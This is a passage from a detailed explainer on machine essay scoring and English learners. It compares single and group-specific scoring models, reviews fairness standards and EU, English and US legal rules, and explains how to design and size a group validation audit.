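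Exam bodies can avoid this problem by never giving the scoring model information about the student, but the essay itself can still reveal such information. A student may write about moving from Guatemala, for example, and the experiments with labels do not show how much such a sentence would affect the score of an essay several hundred words long.

### What edited answers leave out

These experiments keep the content of an answer the same, or nearly so, and therefore measure only the points the machine deducts for wording. That is the right thing to isolate on a science test, but it is not the whole disadvantage of taking the test in a second language, because limited vocabulary often changes the content too. A student who lacks the word for "evaporation" may describe the process clumsily, but may also leave that step out or choose an easier example, and the experiments don't measure the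 effect of those last two choices.

The edits are also cruder than the writing they imitate. Random typing errors look like carelessness, whereas a missing article in every second sentence suggests a second-language writer, and a model may have learned to associate that pattern with weaker essays. Walsh and Ivan note that their random errors lack the patterns of human ones, and they present this as a worst case for the machine. That is reasonable for testing whether the machine can cope with garbled text, but not for testing bias. In their sample, 80 percent of the students were native or near-native speakers, and only 19 of 318 rated their English below "advanced".

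The pattern in Jadhav and colleagues' non-native versions comes from the researchers' own idea of how such students write. It blends habits from several first languages into one style, though the TOEFL results suggest that a model can treat German and Japanese speakers quite differently. All their edits also start from a polished answer and make it worse. The learners whom Fan and Yun found most under-scored wrote long sentences with many subordinate clauses, and adding errors to a fluent writer's essay will not reproduce that style.

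It would be more realistic to work in the opposite direction, taking real answers by English learners and having an editor correct the English without changing the ideas. Researchers could then give both versions to the machine and to human raters who do not know which is which. If the correction raised the raters' scores by 0.1 points and the machine's by 0.4, the machine would be deducting 0.3 points more than the raters for the same language. *Content vs. Form* (2026) does part of this. It uses large language models to rewrite real persuasive essays by American students in several styles, to find out how much of the score gap between richer and poorer students comes from content and how much from style. However, a language model may improve an argument while it polishes the sentences, so people would still need to check that each pair of essays makes the same points.

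## One scoring model or several for students learning English

An exam body concerned about how a machine scores English learners has to decide whether to use one model for all students. Researchers have taken roughly four positions on this.

Loukina and colleagues make the clearest case for scoring all groups with one model. They liken a model that uses group membership, even indirectly, to someone who can "hold the thumb on the scale". They argue that people of equal ability should get equal scores in an international exam.

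Fan and Yun also want a common model, but they change its training by giving learners' essays more weight or by having the model compare them directly with native speakers' essays. Guo and colleagues disagree with the extra weight and recommend keeping learners' answers in their natural proportion.

More researchers have experimented with group-specific models than have argued for using them. In 1999, ETS researchers said that developing such models was a next step. In *Automated assessment of non-native learner essays*, Vajjala (2016) gave a scoring model the writer's first language as an input and judged it useful for some purposes.

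The last position keeps the common model but has people score the essays of students for whom it has not been shown to work well. Zhang and Wilson come close to this when they recommend human-scored tests for learners whom the machine flags as at risk. Enright and Quinlan instead pair e-rater with a human rater on TOEFL's independent essay, so nobody has to decide which groups need a human rater.

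### Early results with e-rater

Burstein and Chodorow (1999), in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, trained e-rater on 255 essays for each of two topics from the Test of Written English. Non-native speakers wrote three quarters of these essays. The table shows e-rater's mean score minus the human mean for 1,138 other essays, each scored from 1 to 6.

| First language | Essays | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
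|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 297 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Chinese | 292 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Spanish | 269 | −0.26 | −0.38 |
| English, born in the US | 200 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| English, born elsewhere | 80 | +0.20 | −0.08 |

The shortfall in machine scores for Spanish speakers was around three times the usual limit of 0.10 standard deviations. Burstein and Chodorow called the differences small because they were a fraction of a point, but the scores had a standard deviation of about one point. Compression toward the middle can't explain the shortfall, because Spanish speakers were slightly below average and compression would have raised their scores. Agreement within one point did not reveal the problem, because it was about 93 percent for Spanish speakers, much the same as for everyone else. A machine that gave every essay a 4 would have reached 84 percent.

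The regression model used largely the same features as models trained mainly on native speakers' essays. Burstein and Chodorow concluded that the features carry over from one population to the other. However, the same feature can be useful for both populations and still need a different weight for each. Burstein and Chodorow planned to build models for individual language groups once they had enough essays.

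Weigle's 2013 review, *English language learners and automated scoring of essays*, shifted attention from the model to the purpose of the test. It distinguishes between learners who attend school in English and people who study English in their own countries, and between learning to write and writing to learn something else. A history student in Houston and a TOEFL candidate in Seoul who make the same mistakes need not lose the same number of points.

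### When one feature means different things

The best argument for separate models is that a feature may predict quality differently in different groups. *Differential feature functioning* is a method for finding such features. Zhang, Dorans and colleagues at ETS described it in the chapter *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring* (2017). Madnani, Loukina and colleagues built it into free software, which they described in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (2017).

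For each human score, the analyst calculates the average value of one feature among the essays from each group that received that score. Suppose the feature is the number of missing articles per 100 words. The table uses invented numbers to show the averages for other students and two possible patterns for English learners.

| Human score | Other students | Learners, pattern A | Learners, pattern B |
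|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A model trained on the other students, with missing articles as its only feature, would learn to score an essay as 5 minus the number of missing articles. Under pattern A, it scores learners half a point too low at every level, and adding half a point to each learner's score would correct this. Under pattern B, it gives learners 2.5 on average at every level, so weak writers gain half a point and the best lose a point and a half. Adding a constant can't correct these errors, because the number of missing articles is unrelated to the quality of learners' essays. The developer has to set the feature's weight to zero, either for learners or for everyone.

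Real features do differ between groups. In the speaking data used by Loukina and colleagues, first language explained from less than 0.1 to 11 percent of the variation among responses with the same human score, depending on the feature, with a median of 3.4 percent. Random rater error inflates these figures somewhat. Loukina and colleagues also tested only for shifts in level, as in pattern A, and not for whether a feature tracks quality more closely in one language group than in another. A developer would need to know that before giving each group its own weights.

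Madnani and colleagues note that the method doesn't suit some kinds of machine learning and that a very long list of features makes the results hard to interpret. A network such as DeBERTa has no list of named features to check.

At first glance, Vajjala's results seem to support using the writer's first language in scoring. On 3,207 TOEFL essays, a model based on connecting words such as "however" had a correlation of 0.16 with the human-assigned bands. The correlation rose to 0.40 when the model also used the essay topic and the writer's first language, but adding the topic alone made no difference. Vajjala suggests that writers with different first languages use connecting words differently.

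Another explanation is that the model may be using first language to predict how well the average German or Japanese speaker writes. Four different sets of discourse features all reached a correlation of 0.40 with first language included, and between 0.13 and 0.24 without it. Since these weak sets all reached the same value, most of it probably came from first language itself. With all the features included, the correlation was 0.80 with or without first language. On a second collection, from a Cambridge exam, first language had no significant effect, though many languages there had few writers.

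### One essay, two scores

Two models can give the same essay two different scores, even if every feature works identically in both groups. Suppose a machine measures the quality of essays imperfectly. Within each group, 70 percent of the variation in its measurements reflects true scores and the rest is error. True scores average 3.2 for other students and 2.2 for learners. The model that minimizes squared error within a group then pulls each measurement toward the group's mean, just as the best estimate of a true score does:

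0.7 × measured quality + 0.3 × group mean.

An essay with a measured quality of 4 scores one point lower if its writer is on file as an English learner. The learner model gives it 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.2 = 3.46, which rounds to 3. The model for other students gives the same essay 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 3.76, which rounds to 4.

Each model is as accurate as it can be for its own group, so neither is faulty. But the English learner loses a point because of how other English learners write, and writing better would not remove that penalty.

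The effect is worst for strong learners. A learner with a true score of 4 gets 3.46 on average from the learner model. A common model would give this learner about 3.75, if learners make up 15 percent of the students and measured quality has a standard deviation of one point within each group. The separate model therefore roughly doubles the shortfall, from 0.25 to 0.54 points. But it gets the learners' average right, whereas the common model's compression makes that average about 0.2 points too high. An exam body that checked only group means would prefer the separate models.

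Loukina and colleagues' language-specific models initially gave the right mean score for each language group. But when the researchers put human and machine scores on the same scale with the same spread, as some developers do before reporting scores, German speakers' machine scores averaged 0.35 standard deviations above their human scores and Japanese speakers' averaged 0.24 below. With the common model, the figures were +0.08 and −0.26. Using language-specific models instead of the common one therefore widened the gap between the two groups' errors from 0.34 to 0.59, while raising the correlation with human scores only from 0.71 to 0.72. These were spoken answers, so the comparison would be worth repeating with essays.

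Different feature weights can also give identical essays different scores, sometimes in the learner's favor. Under pattern B, a learner model would give missing articles no weight when scoring organization, so if a learner and a classmate submitted the same essay with many missing articles, the learner would score higher. A rater following the rubric would give both copies the same score without knowing who wrote them, because organization can be judged from the text. The learner label is useful only because the scoring model measures organization badly.

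E-rater and the Texas program both already use a separate model for each question. This doesn't raise the same problem as using a separate model for students learning English, because everyone who answers a question gets the same model.

### Using the label only in training

A developer can use group labels to train a model and then give it only the text when it scores. Identical essays must then get the same score. Fan and Yun tried several such methods. The table shows how far each model under-scored strong English learners relative to strong native speakers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

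| Training method | Gap for strong learners | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| Learners' essays weighted about 6.5 times as heavily | 0.094 | 0.732 |
| Group information removed | 0.071 | 0.701 |
| Matched essays | 0.062 | 0.756 |

Extra weight barely helped. The researchers used adversarial training to remove group information. This method penalizes the scoring model whenever a second network can predict a writer's group from the scoring model's internal representation of the essay. It cut the gap by 31 percent but made the scores less accurate.

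The matching method works on three essays at a time: a starting essay, an essay with nearly the same human score by a writer from the other group, and an essay with a clearly different score. Training pulls the representations of the first two together and pushes the third away. The method cut the gap by 40 percent and raised agreement, but lowered all scores by about 0.03. Pairing every native speaker's essay with a learner's, but not the reverse, reduced the gap about half as much.

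The learners' and native speakers' essays came largely from different collections, so the method may have partly trained the model to convert one collection's scale into the other's.

More generally, leaving out the label may also achieve little. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied models that use a protected characteristic in training but not in making decisions. If the other information x completely determines the group z, then z = g(x) for some function g, and any rule f(x, z) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)). The new rule makes the same decisions without receiving the label. In essay scoring, such a rule would give identical texts identical scores, but it might give different scores to two texts that differed only in a phrase that reveals the writer's group.

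If a model's inputs only partly reveal a person's group, the results can be stranger. Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring records in which decisions had depended only on work experience, and men had more of it. They then trained a model to hire men and women at similar rates without access to anyone's sex. The model relied on hair length, so it rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men.

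Essays are probably closer to this case, because Kwako and Ormerod could recover learner status only weakly from XLNet's internal states on most topics. A correction that depends on an essay sounding like a learner's would miss fluent learners, who need it most according to Fan and Yun's evidence.

The analogy is limited because Lipton and colleagues studied models that equalize the rate of favorable decisions between groups, and an exam body has no reason to equalize average scores. A developer who only wants equally good essays to score equally has less need for a proxy for group membership. A correction based on the writing can also be better than one based on the label, because it also applies to a former English learner who still omits articles. A model trained to score without the label gives identical essays the same score, but a developer should still check pairs of nearly identical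 essays, for example by removing a sentence about the writer's home country and scoring the essay again.

### Small groups and a changing label

In 1999, e-rater needed about 270 scored essays per question, including fifty at each score from 2 to 6. A separate model for students learning English would need all of those essays to come from English learners. On the median question in the California science test, 3.76 percent of English learners' answers earned the top score, so a developer drawing at random would have to score about 1,330 of their answers to find fifty with the top score. Some of those questions had only about 200 answers from English learners in total, and at the same rate only seven or eight of them would have earned the top score.

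Guo and colleagues trained a model only on English learners' answers, and it performed badly on these small questions. But they tested it on all students together, so their study doesn't show how well such a model would score English learners, the only students an exam would use it for.

A single model for all learners would also cover groups that machines score quite differently. If Burstein and Chodorow had added 0.13 points to every non-native speaker's score, the group's mean error would have been zero, but Spanish speakers' scores would still have been about 0.2 points too low and Chinese speakers' scores 0.2 points too high. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* found comparable differences among eleven first languages. Learners' level of English matters too, as Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) report in *An exploratory study of the construct measured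 by automated writing scores* that e-rater's scores tended to track human-rated features of learners' writing more closely after a period of English study than before it.

Splitting English learners into smaller groups would make the models fit better but leave less data for each one. The English learner label would also still be an administrative decision. The California records have seven categories of English proficiency, and Guo and colleagues left out two because those categories fit neither English learners nor other students.

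With separate models, a student who lost the label in March would move to the other model. In the example above, the same essay would then score 0.3 points higher, with no change in the student's English. If schools also used the exam to decide when to remove the label, a low score from the learner model could help keep a student on it. Setting scores by group membership may also be unlawful.

### Sending some students to human raters

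Tamez-Robledo (2024), in *Is It Fair and Accurate for AI to Grade Standardized Tests?*, raises the possibility that Texas could flag answers for human review when English learners use Spanish. Rocio Raña, whose company LangInnov makes automatically scored language tests for bilingual children, objects that this would be a form of discrimination, since it would treat their essays differently from those of children who write only in English. (In spring 2024 the Texas program gave essays that were mostly in Spanish an automatic zero.)

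Raña objects to how fast Texas adopted machine scoring, not to machine scoring itself, and would allow two to five years for testing and adjustment. Her objection to separate treatment seems too strong if the human raters are more accurate, but it points to a real difficulty.

Suppose people score all the learners in the example above, and the common model scores everyone else. A learner with a true score of 4 now gets 4 on average, while an equally good classmate gets 3.75. A learner with a true score of 2 gets 2, while an equally good classmate gets about 2.3 because the model raises low scores. Human scoring makes the learners' scores more accurate, but it lowers most of them because most learners in the example are below average. The group's mean falls by about 0.2 points. The effect would be smaller in Texas, where compression appears to be weak.

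Sending all responses from emergent bilingual students to human raters would also be expensive. Human raters already gave the final score to 28 percent of Texas responses in spring 2024, and emergent bilingual students wrote nearly a quarter of the responses in the random check. If the state had also sent all of these students' responses to human raters, the share scored by humans would have risen to about 45 percent.

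Essays can be routed by properties of the response, such as unfamiliar vocabulary or a low-confidence machine score, without using the English learner label, so two identical essays go to the same kind of scorer. This protects learners only if the confidence estimate is reliable for them. Enright and Quinlan's arrangement treats all students alike but requires a human rater for every essay.

An exam body with a new, untested model could instead have people score everyone for a year while the machine scores the same responses. Nobody's result would depend on the machine, and the exam body would get the paired scores it needs to check every group. This costs more than hand-scoring only the students learning English, but the extra cost ends once the checks are finished.

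### Language errors in science and in writing

If a model penalizes missing articles on a science test, where grammar shouldn't affect the score, the sensible fix is to make it ignore those errors for all students. This helps learners most, but it also helps fluent students who type carelessly. Correct ideas expressed in unusual words are a harder problem. To score them, a model needs more examples of how learners express those ideas, which is a reason to add learners' answers to the common model's training set.

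On a writing test, some errors have to count. Madnani and colleagues give the example of people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet. Their advantage on a test of English comprehension is fair because it is part of what the test measures. Using articles correctly is likewise part of what a conventions score measures. If a separate model for learners gave missing articles less weight, it would excuse learners from part of the rubric, and a university reading the score would not know.

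A missing article should have little effect on a score for ideas. The important choice here is whether to use separate models for different parts of the rubric. A model for ideas can ignore missing articles for all students, while a model for conventions counts them for all students. Some exams, such as the Texas one, already score the two parts separately. Separate scores are not enough, as New Zealand's results showed, because language errors can still affect a machine's content score. But a developer can test for that effect and correct it without knowing which students are English learners.

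### Separate checks without separate models

Overall figures can hide errors in one group, so each group needs its own validation, but that doesn't mean each group needs its own model. Auditors can use group labels to compare scores afterward without giving the labels to the scoring program.

A single model for all students may pass fairness tests in every group. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models for a French language exam with the three fairness measures from Loukina and colleagues, and reported no bias by gender, task or the language test-takers use. There were exceptions among essays with weak agreement. In one case, language explained 20 percent of the variation in the size of scoring errors, which is too much to describe as small, although such results appeared in only one of the ten models trained for cross-validation. The researchers also found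 no substantial differences between versions of the exam, such as those for Canada and for French citizenship.

If a common model fails for one group, the right remedy depends on the cause. The model may count a feature that the test shouldn't measure, it may have been trained on too few good answers by English learners, or it may be inaccurate for all groups at the ends of the scale. Each of these problems has a remedy that applies to all students.

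Separate models need more validation than a common one. An auditor who checked each model only on its own group could approve all of them and miss that equally good writers in different groups get different scores.

Students also belong to several groups at once. An auditor can use the same scores to compare English learners with other students, then girls with boys, then speakers of Spanish with speakers of Vietnamese. But a scoring program with separate models for different groups has to choose one model for a girl who speaks Vietnamese and is still classified as an English learner. Training a model for every combination of two categories of learner status, two of sex and six first languages would require 24 models. Most exams would have too few essays from the smaller groups to train theirs.

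## What standards and law require, and what an adequate group validation contains

In the United States, professional standards already call for test developers to check machine scores separately for each student group, and part of that duty will soon be law in Europe. Neither the standards nor the laws specify an acceptable difference between groups, so exam bodies have mostly borrowed numerical limits from a 2012 paper.

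### The professional standards

The main American code is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three professional associations for education research, psychology and measurement. Under Standard 3.8, which covers written answers scored by people or machines, developers should collect and report evidence for each relevant group that the scores mean what they are supposed to mean. For automated scoring, according to a comment on the standard, this includes reviewing the algorithm for possible bias and evaluating the precision and validity of its scores in all relevant groups. Under Standard 4.19, developers should also document what answers at each score level look like and why the algorithm is a sound way to score them.

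Joanna Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, also relies on the 2014 edition.

The Standards are not law, but the Every Student Succeeds Act, the federal law that governs American state exams, requires those exams to be consistent with recognized professional standards. It also requires states to assess English learners validly and reliably. A state that reported only overall agreement would fall short of Standard 3.8. But the standard lets developers decide which groups are relevant, so the first Texas study could cover Hispanic students and leave out English learners.

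### The limits from 2012

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposed the limits that most later studies use. It defines fairness as comparable validity across groups, so it recommends that developers repeat many of the checks for each group.

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| QWK between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Loss of QWK or correlation compared with two human raters | No more than 0.10 |
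| SMD for all students, in either direction | No more than 0.15 |
| SMD for each group, in either direction | No more than 0.10 |

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain the first limit by noting that at 0.70 the machine accounts for about half the variation in human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. This reasoning applies to the correlation, which QWK equals only when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread. Otherwise, QWK is lower.

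The SMD limits have no comparable derivation. The stricter limit for groups, 0.10, reflects a reasonable worry about systematic differences, but nobody calculated it from the harm such differences do to students.

One criticism is that QWK depends on how reliable the human scores are. Suppose half the variance in human scores reflects true scores and half is rater error. A machine that gave every essay its exact true score would then reach a QWK of 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and fail. PRMSE, the measure based on true scores, avoids this problem.

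Casabianca and colleagues give an example of how far QWK and PRMSE can diverge: a test question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile. If machine and human scores have the same mean and spread, a QWK of 0.86 means that their average squared difference is 2 × (1 − 0.86), or 0.28, of the variance in human scores. Removing rater error subtracts the same amount from the squared difference and the variance, which makes their ratio smaller, so the PRMSE should be at least 0.72. Unequal spreads could lower it, but only to about 0.43. The most likely explanation is that the PRMSE estimate was poor. Estimating PRMSE requires answers with two human scores, and only 568 of the 11,532 test-takers in the study's main data had them. An exam body that reports PRMSE for a small group should therefore include the margin of error.

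A more serious criticism is that the limits may be too loose for exams that a machine scores alone. Joanna Williamson points out that the 2012 framework was mainly for a machine working as a second marker beside a person, and that its creators thought stricter limits might be advisable for a machine scoring alone. If an exam averages the two scores, a machine SMD of −0.10 lowers a group's result by 0.05. If the machine scores alone, the result falls by the full 0.10. In 2024 Texas used the looser limit of 0.15 for each group, although most responses there get only a machine score. A 2022 ETS best-practice guide advises against any single threshold and recommends that developers justify their limits based on the purpose and design of each test.

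The framework's list of checks to repeat for each student group also omits the quality of the human scoring and the relationship between scores and outside measures. These two checks are the most likely to reveal that human raters are too harsh on English learners.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's examples include systems that grade exams counting toward a final evaluation, even if they only propose a grade. The rules would therefore still apply if Estonia let people decide the final grade, as Karjus and colleagues recommend. A tool that only flags teachers' inconsistent grading for a person to investigate is exempt.

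For high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. The instructions for use must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. The Act sets no maximum SMD or minimum QWK.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. A system already in use on that date is covered only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether retraining a scoring model on a new year's essays would count as a significant change. If it does not, a state exam body could put a model into service in 2027 and not have to comply for almost three years.

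The same regulation makes group audits easier. Since July 2026, providers and users of AI systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. English learner status is not on the EU's list of sensitive data, though a first language can suggest ethnic origin. An exam body that wants to compare results across years should save the group results before deleting individual records.

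### English rules on who may mark

In England, Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work in the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels, so the Texas arrangement would not comply. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces this rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who makes judgments about a student's attainment.

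Ofqual's rules also require markers to consider all the admissible evidence in a response. That would be hard to prove for a neural network, which might base its score on only the first half of an essay. Joanna Williamson concludes that current evidence doesn't support AI marking of high-stakes qualifications in general, and that each qualification needs its own evidence. Ofqual does encourage research on using AI to check human markers, the kind of use the EU exempts.

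The English rule protects students from an unvalidated model, but it does not replace group validation. A person who sees the machine's score before marking may just agree with it, and human markers can treat groups unequally even without a machine.

### American civil rights law

American federal law now protects less against unintended bias than it once did. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Title VI does not mention language, but in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) the Supreme Court found that San Francisco's school system had violated it by giving no help to Chinese-speaking students who did not understand English.

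For decades, Education Department regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, which NJSBA's *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations* defines as the unequal effect of a neutral policy, without intent to discriminate. These regulations could have applied to a scoring model that lowered English learners' scores for something the test should not measure. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals could not sue under such regulations, so students depended on the department to enforce them.

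The U.S. Department of Education removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on July 24, 2026 (*Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations*, 2026). Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) report in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* that the regulations were more than 60 years old. In its announcement, the department objected that demographic data alone could establish a violation, which it said pushed schools toward racial balancing. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) write in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated* that the department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination. They expect a legal challenge and note that state civil rights laws still apply.

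The federal government had already withdrawn its 2015 guidance on the rights of the country's more than 5 million English learners (Chalkbeat, *Trump administration rolls back pivotal guidance about educational rights of English learners*, 2025). Craven (2025), writing for an education equity group, stresses that the laws behind the guidance have not changed. One of them, the Equal Educational Opportunities Act, requires schools to take appropriate action against language barriers that keep students from participating equally in instruction. The act seems to apply more clearly to a proficiency test that wrongly keeps fluent students in English-support classes than to an essay score on a state exam.

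Under current federal enforcement, an exam body probably runs a greater legal risk by giving English learners their own scoring model than by using a common model that under-scores them. The common model's error is unintended, but a separate model treats English learners differently on purpose, and a court might regard learner status as a stand-in for national origin. Using group labels only to check scores afterward should not raise this problem, because it changes nobody's result.

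### Naming the groups in advance

Neither law nor professional standards lay down a procedure, so the exam body has to write its own, and it should do so before anyone sees the results. If it compares ten groups on eight questions, it runs 80 tests, and at the usual 5 percent level about four will look significant even if the model is perfectly fair. Without a plan, it could dismiss a real problem as a chance result, or report only the groups that passed.

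The plan should name a few main comparisons, such as English learners against other students on every question, and treat any other differences as tentative findings to check with new essays. Former English learners need their own category, because if the audit counts them with students who grew up speaking English, a penalty on second-language writing will lower scores in both groups and look smaller than it is.

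The plan also has to specify which standard deviation to use in calculating the SMD. A shortfall of 0.15 points is an SMD of −0.10 if the standard deviation is 1.5 points and −0.15 if it is 1.0. English learners' scores are often less spread out than other students', so dividing by their own standard deviation makes the same loss look larger. Using the standard deviation of all students' scores avoids this, and reporting the difference in points as well lets readers judge its size.

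Finally, the plan should specify what happens if the model fails. For example, people could score every student's answer to that question until the developer fixes the model.

### Drawing and scoring the sample

The exam body should draw essays at random from all responses in the live exam, including those that got an automatic zero. Essays that the program selected for human marking, like those in New Zealand's 2026 review, are not representative. Field-test essays are not enough either. Williamson, Xi and Breyer warned that students are likely to write differently when they know a machine will score them.

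The analyst should sample essays at random within each group, because a simple random sample contains too few from small groups. If 15 percent of students are English learners, a simple random sample of 2,000 essays includes about 300 by learners. Drawing 1,000 essays by learners and 1,000 by other students requires the same amount of marking and reduces the margin of error on the learners' SMD from 0.07 to 0.04. The analyst then weights the two groups by 0.15 and 0.85 to calculate overall figures.

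Raters should not see the machine's score or know the writer's group. At least some essays in each group need two independent human scores so that the auditor can correct for rater error. For a smaller subset, the exam body should also collect an outside measure, such as later course grades, to check the raters.

### Testing at equal ability and near the pass mark

Compression toward the middle can distort a group's SMD, so for each group the auditor should report both the plain difference between machine and human means and the difference among students with the same true score. Joanna Williamson recommends a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang at ETS as a straightforward example of reporting both.

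Even the second difference is an average over all levels of ability, and errors matter most near the pass mark. Suppose that an essay alone decides whether a student passes, and that scores follow a bell curve. If the pass mark is at a group's mean, an SMD of −0.10 causes an additional 4 percent of the group to fail. If the pass mark is two standard deviations below the mean, the increase is only about 0.6 percent of the group. The harm done by a model that meets the usual limit therefore depends heavily on where the pass mark is.

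The most direct check is to count the students whose result changes. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 English learners in the sample would get a different result from the machine than from the raters, and that 60 of them would lose a pass while 30 would gain one. If the changes were due only to chance, about 45 would go each way, give or take 9. The machine evidently scores these students lower than the raters do around the pass mark. If other students also lose two passes for every one they gain, the machine probably scores everyone too low, and the exam body can correct this by adjusting all scores. If other students' losses and gains are about equal, the problem is specific to English learners.

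### Publishing by question and repeating the check

The exam body should publish results for every question, since opposite errors can cancel out across questions too. For each question and group, it should report the number of essays, the mean human and machine scores, the SMD with its margin of error, and the QWK next to the agreement between two human raters. It should separately report how many students in each group got an automatic zero, which the Texas study left out, and how many had their essay scored by a person.

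A published result applies only to the model that produced it. Retraining on new essays creates a new model, even if the program's name stays the same. If the model is retrained after the exam but before students get their scores, as in Texas, the final check has to use the retrained version.

Prompted language models are harder to keep track of, since the companies that own them can change them without notice. Even an unchanged model can give the same essay different scores. Joanna Williamson cites an experiment in which lowering a setting that controls randomness made scores more variable for some models and student populations. An exam body that uses such a model should fix the version, score the sample several times and compare how much the scores vary in each group.

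A group validation can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. A new curriculum, a different mix of students or a few years of coaching can alter the relationship between what students write and the scores the model gives them.

### How many essays a group needs

The margin of error on an SMD comes from how much machine and human scores differ from essay to essay. If the two have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2 × (1 − ρ) in units of the scores' variance. With n essays, the 95 percent margin is

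1.96 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)/n).

For a correlation of 0.8 and 200 essays, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.4/200), or about 0.09. For 1,000 essays, it is about 0.04. The margin also shrinks as machine and raters agree more closely. With 200 essays, it is 0.11 at a correlation of 0.7 and 0.06 at 0.9.

The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.8. The third column gives the chance that the audit detects a true SMD of 0.10, which requires the 95 percent interval to exclude zero. The last column gives the chance that the audit confirms that a model with a true SMD of zero is fair, which requires the whole interval to lie between −0.10 and 0.10.

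| Essays from the group | Margin of error | Chance of detecting an SMD of 0.10 | Chance of confirming a fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 20% | None |
| 100 | 0.12 | 35% | None |
| 200 | 0.09 | 61% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.06 | 94% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A sample of 200 essays is too small to reliably distinguish an SMD of 0.10 from one near zero. If the measured value is 0.10, the true value could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19. With fewer than 154 essays, the interval around the measured value is wider than the permitted range, so no result could show that the model meets the limit.

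Many exam bodies only check whether the measured SMD is below 0.10. With 50 essays, a perfectly fair model would fail that check about a quarter of the time, and a model with a true SMD of 0.15 would pass it more than a quarter of the time. The 98 essays by Asian students in the ETS study of synthetic essays would give a margin of error of about 0.12, which is larger than the 0.10 limit.

Scoring more essays once improves the precision of the SMD more than scoring the same essays twice. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.8, scoring 200 essays twice takes 400 ratings but gives the same precision as scoring 267 essays once. Second ratings are mainly useful for estimating rater error, which is needed to compare students with the same true score. With 200 double-scored essays, the estimated reliability would be roughly 0.80 ± 0.04. If two groups' means are one standard deviation apart,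 the error in reliability alone makes the estimated gap between equally able students in the two groups uncertain by about 0.04 standard deviations, in addition to the ordinary margin of error. An exam body on a tight budget might have one person score 1,000 essays from each main group and a second person score 300 of them again.

### An empirical Bayes test for small groups

Some groups will never supply 500 essays on one question. A state may have only 50 students a year who speak Somali at home and answer a particular question. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (December 2025) proposes a fairness test that is robust to small samples. Researchers at ETS had applied the same general idea to biased test questions around 2000.

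An empirical Bayes method combines a group's own result with what the other results suggest is likely. Suppose an auditor has SMDs for Somali speakers on many questions, each from 50 essays, and that on one question the measured SMD is −0.20. Its standard error is √(0.4/50), or 0.089, so an ordinary test would call the result significant. But suppose also that, after allowing for chance, the true SMDs on all these questions seem to average zero with a standard deviation of only 0.05. A true value of −0.20 would then be very unusual, and bad luck in the sample is a better explanation for most of it. The method gives the measured value a weight of

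0.05²/(0.05² + 0.089²) = 0.24,

and the estimate shrinks from −0.20 to about −0.05. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.044, which leaves a probability of about 11 or 12 percent that the true SMD is below −0.10.

The auditor then needs a rule for acting on that probability. The 2025 test uses loss functions, which rate how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a real penalty is ten times as bad as sending a fair question to human raters, human scoring is better whenever the probability of a penalty exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. In this example the question would go to human raters, but if both mistakes were equally bad, it would still be scored by machine.

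This kind of calculation assumes that the question under study resembles the others and, usually, that the true SMDs follow a bell curve. It also treats the estimated spread of 0.05 as known, though with only five or six questions that estimate could easily be half or double the real value. If the spread were 0.10, the measured value would have a weight of 0.56, and the estimated SMD would be −0.11 instead of −0.05.

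The first assumption is the riskiest for small language groups. If the model scores Somali speakers 0.20 standard deviations too low on one question, perhaps because it treats a phrase common in essays on that topic as an error, the method will usually shrink the estimated penalty to about a quarter of that size. Pooling different language groups on one question is riskier still, since Gemma's scores for TOEFL essays by German and Japanese speakers differed far too much for one group to be a good guide to another. It is safer to pool one group's results over similar questions scored by the same kind of model. Even then, a small shrunken estimate is weak evidence of fairness, and the exam body should add more human-scored essays from that group each year while the model stays the same.
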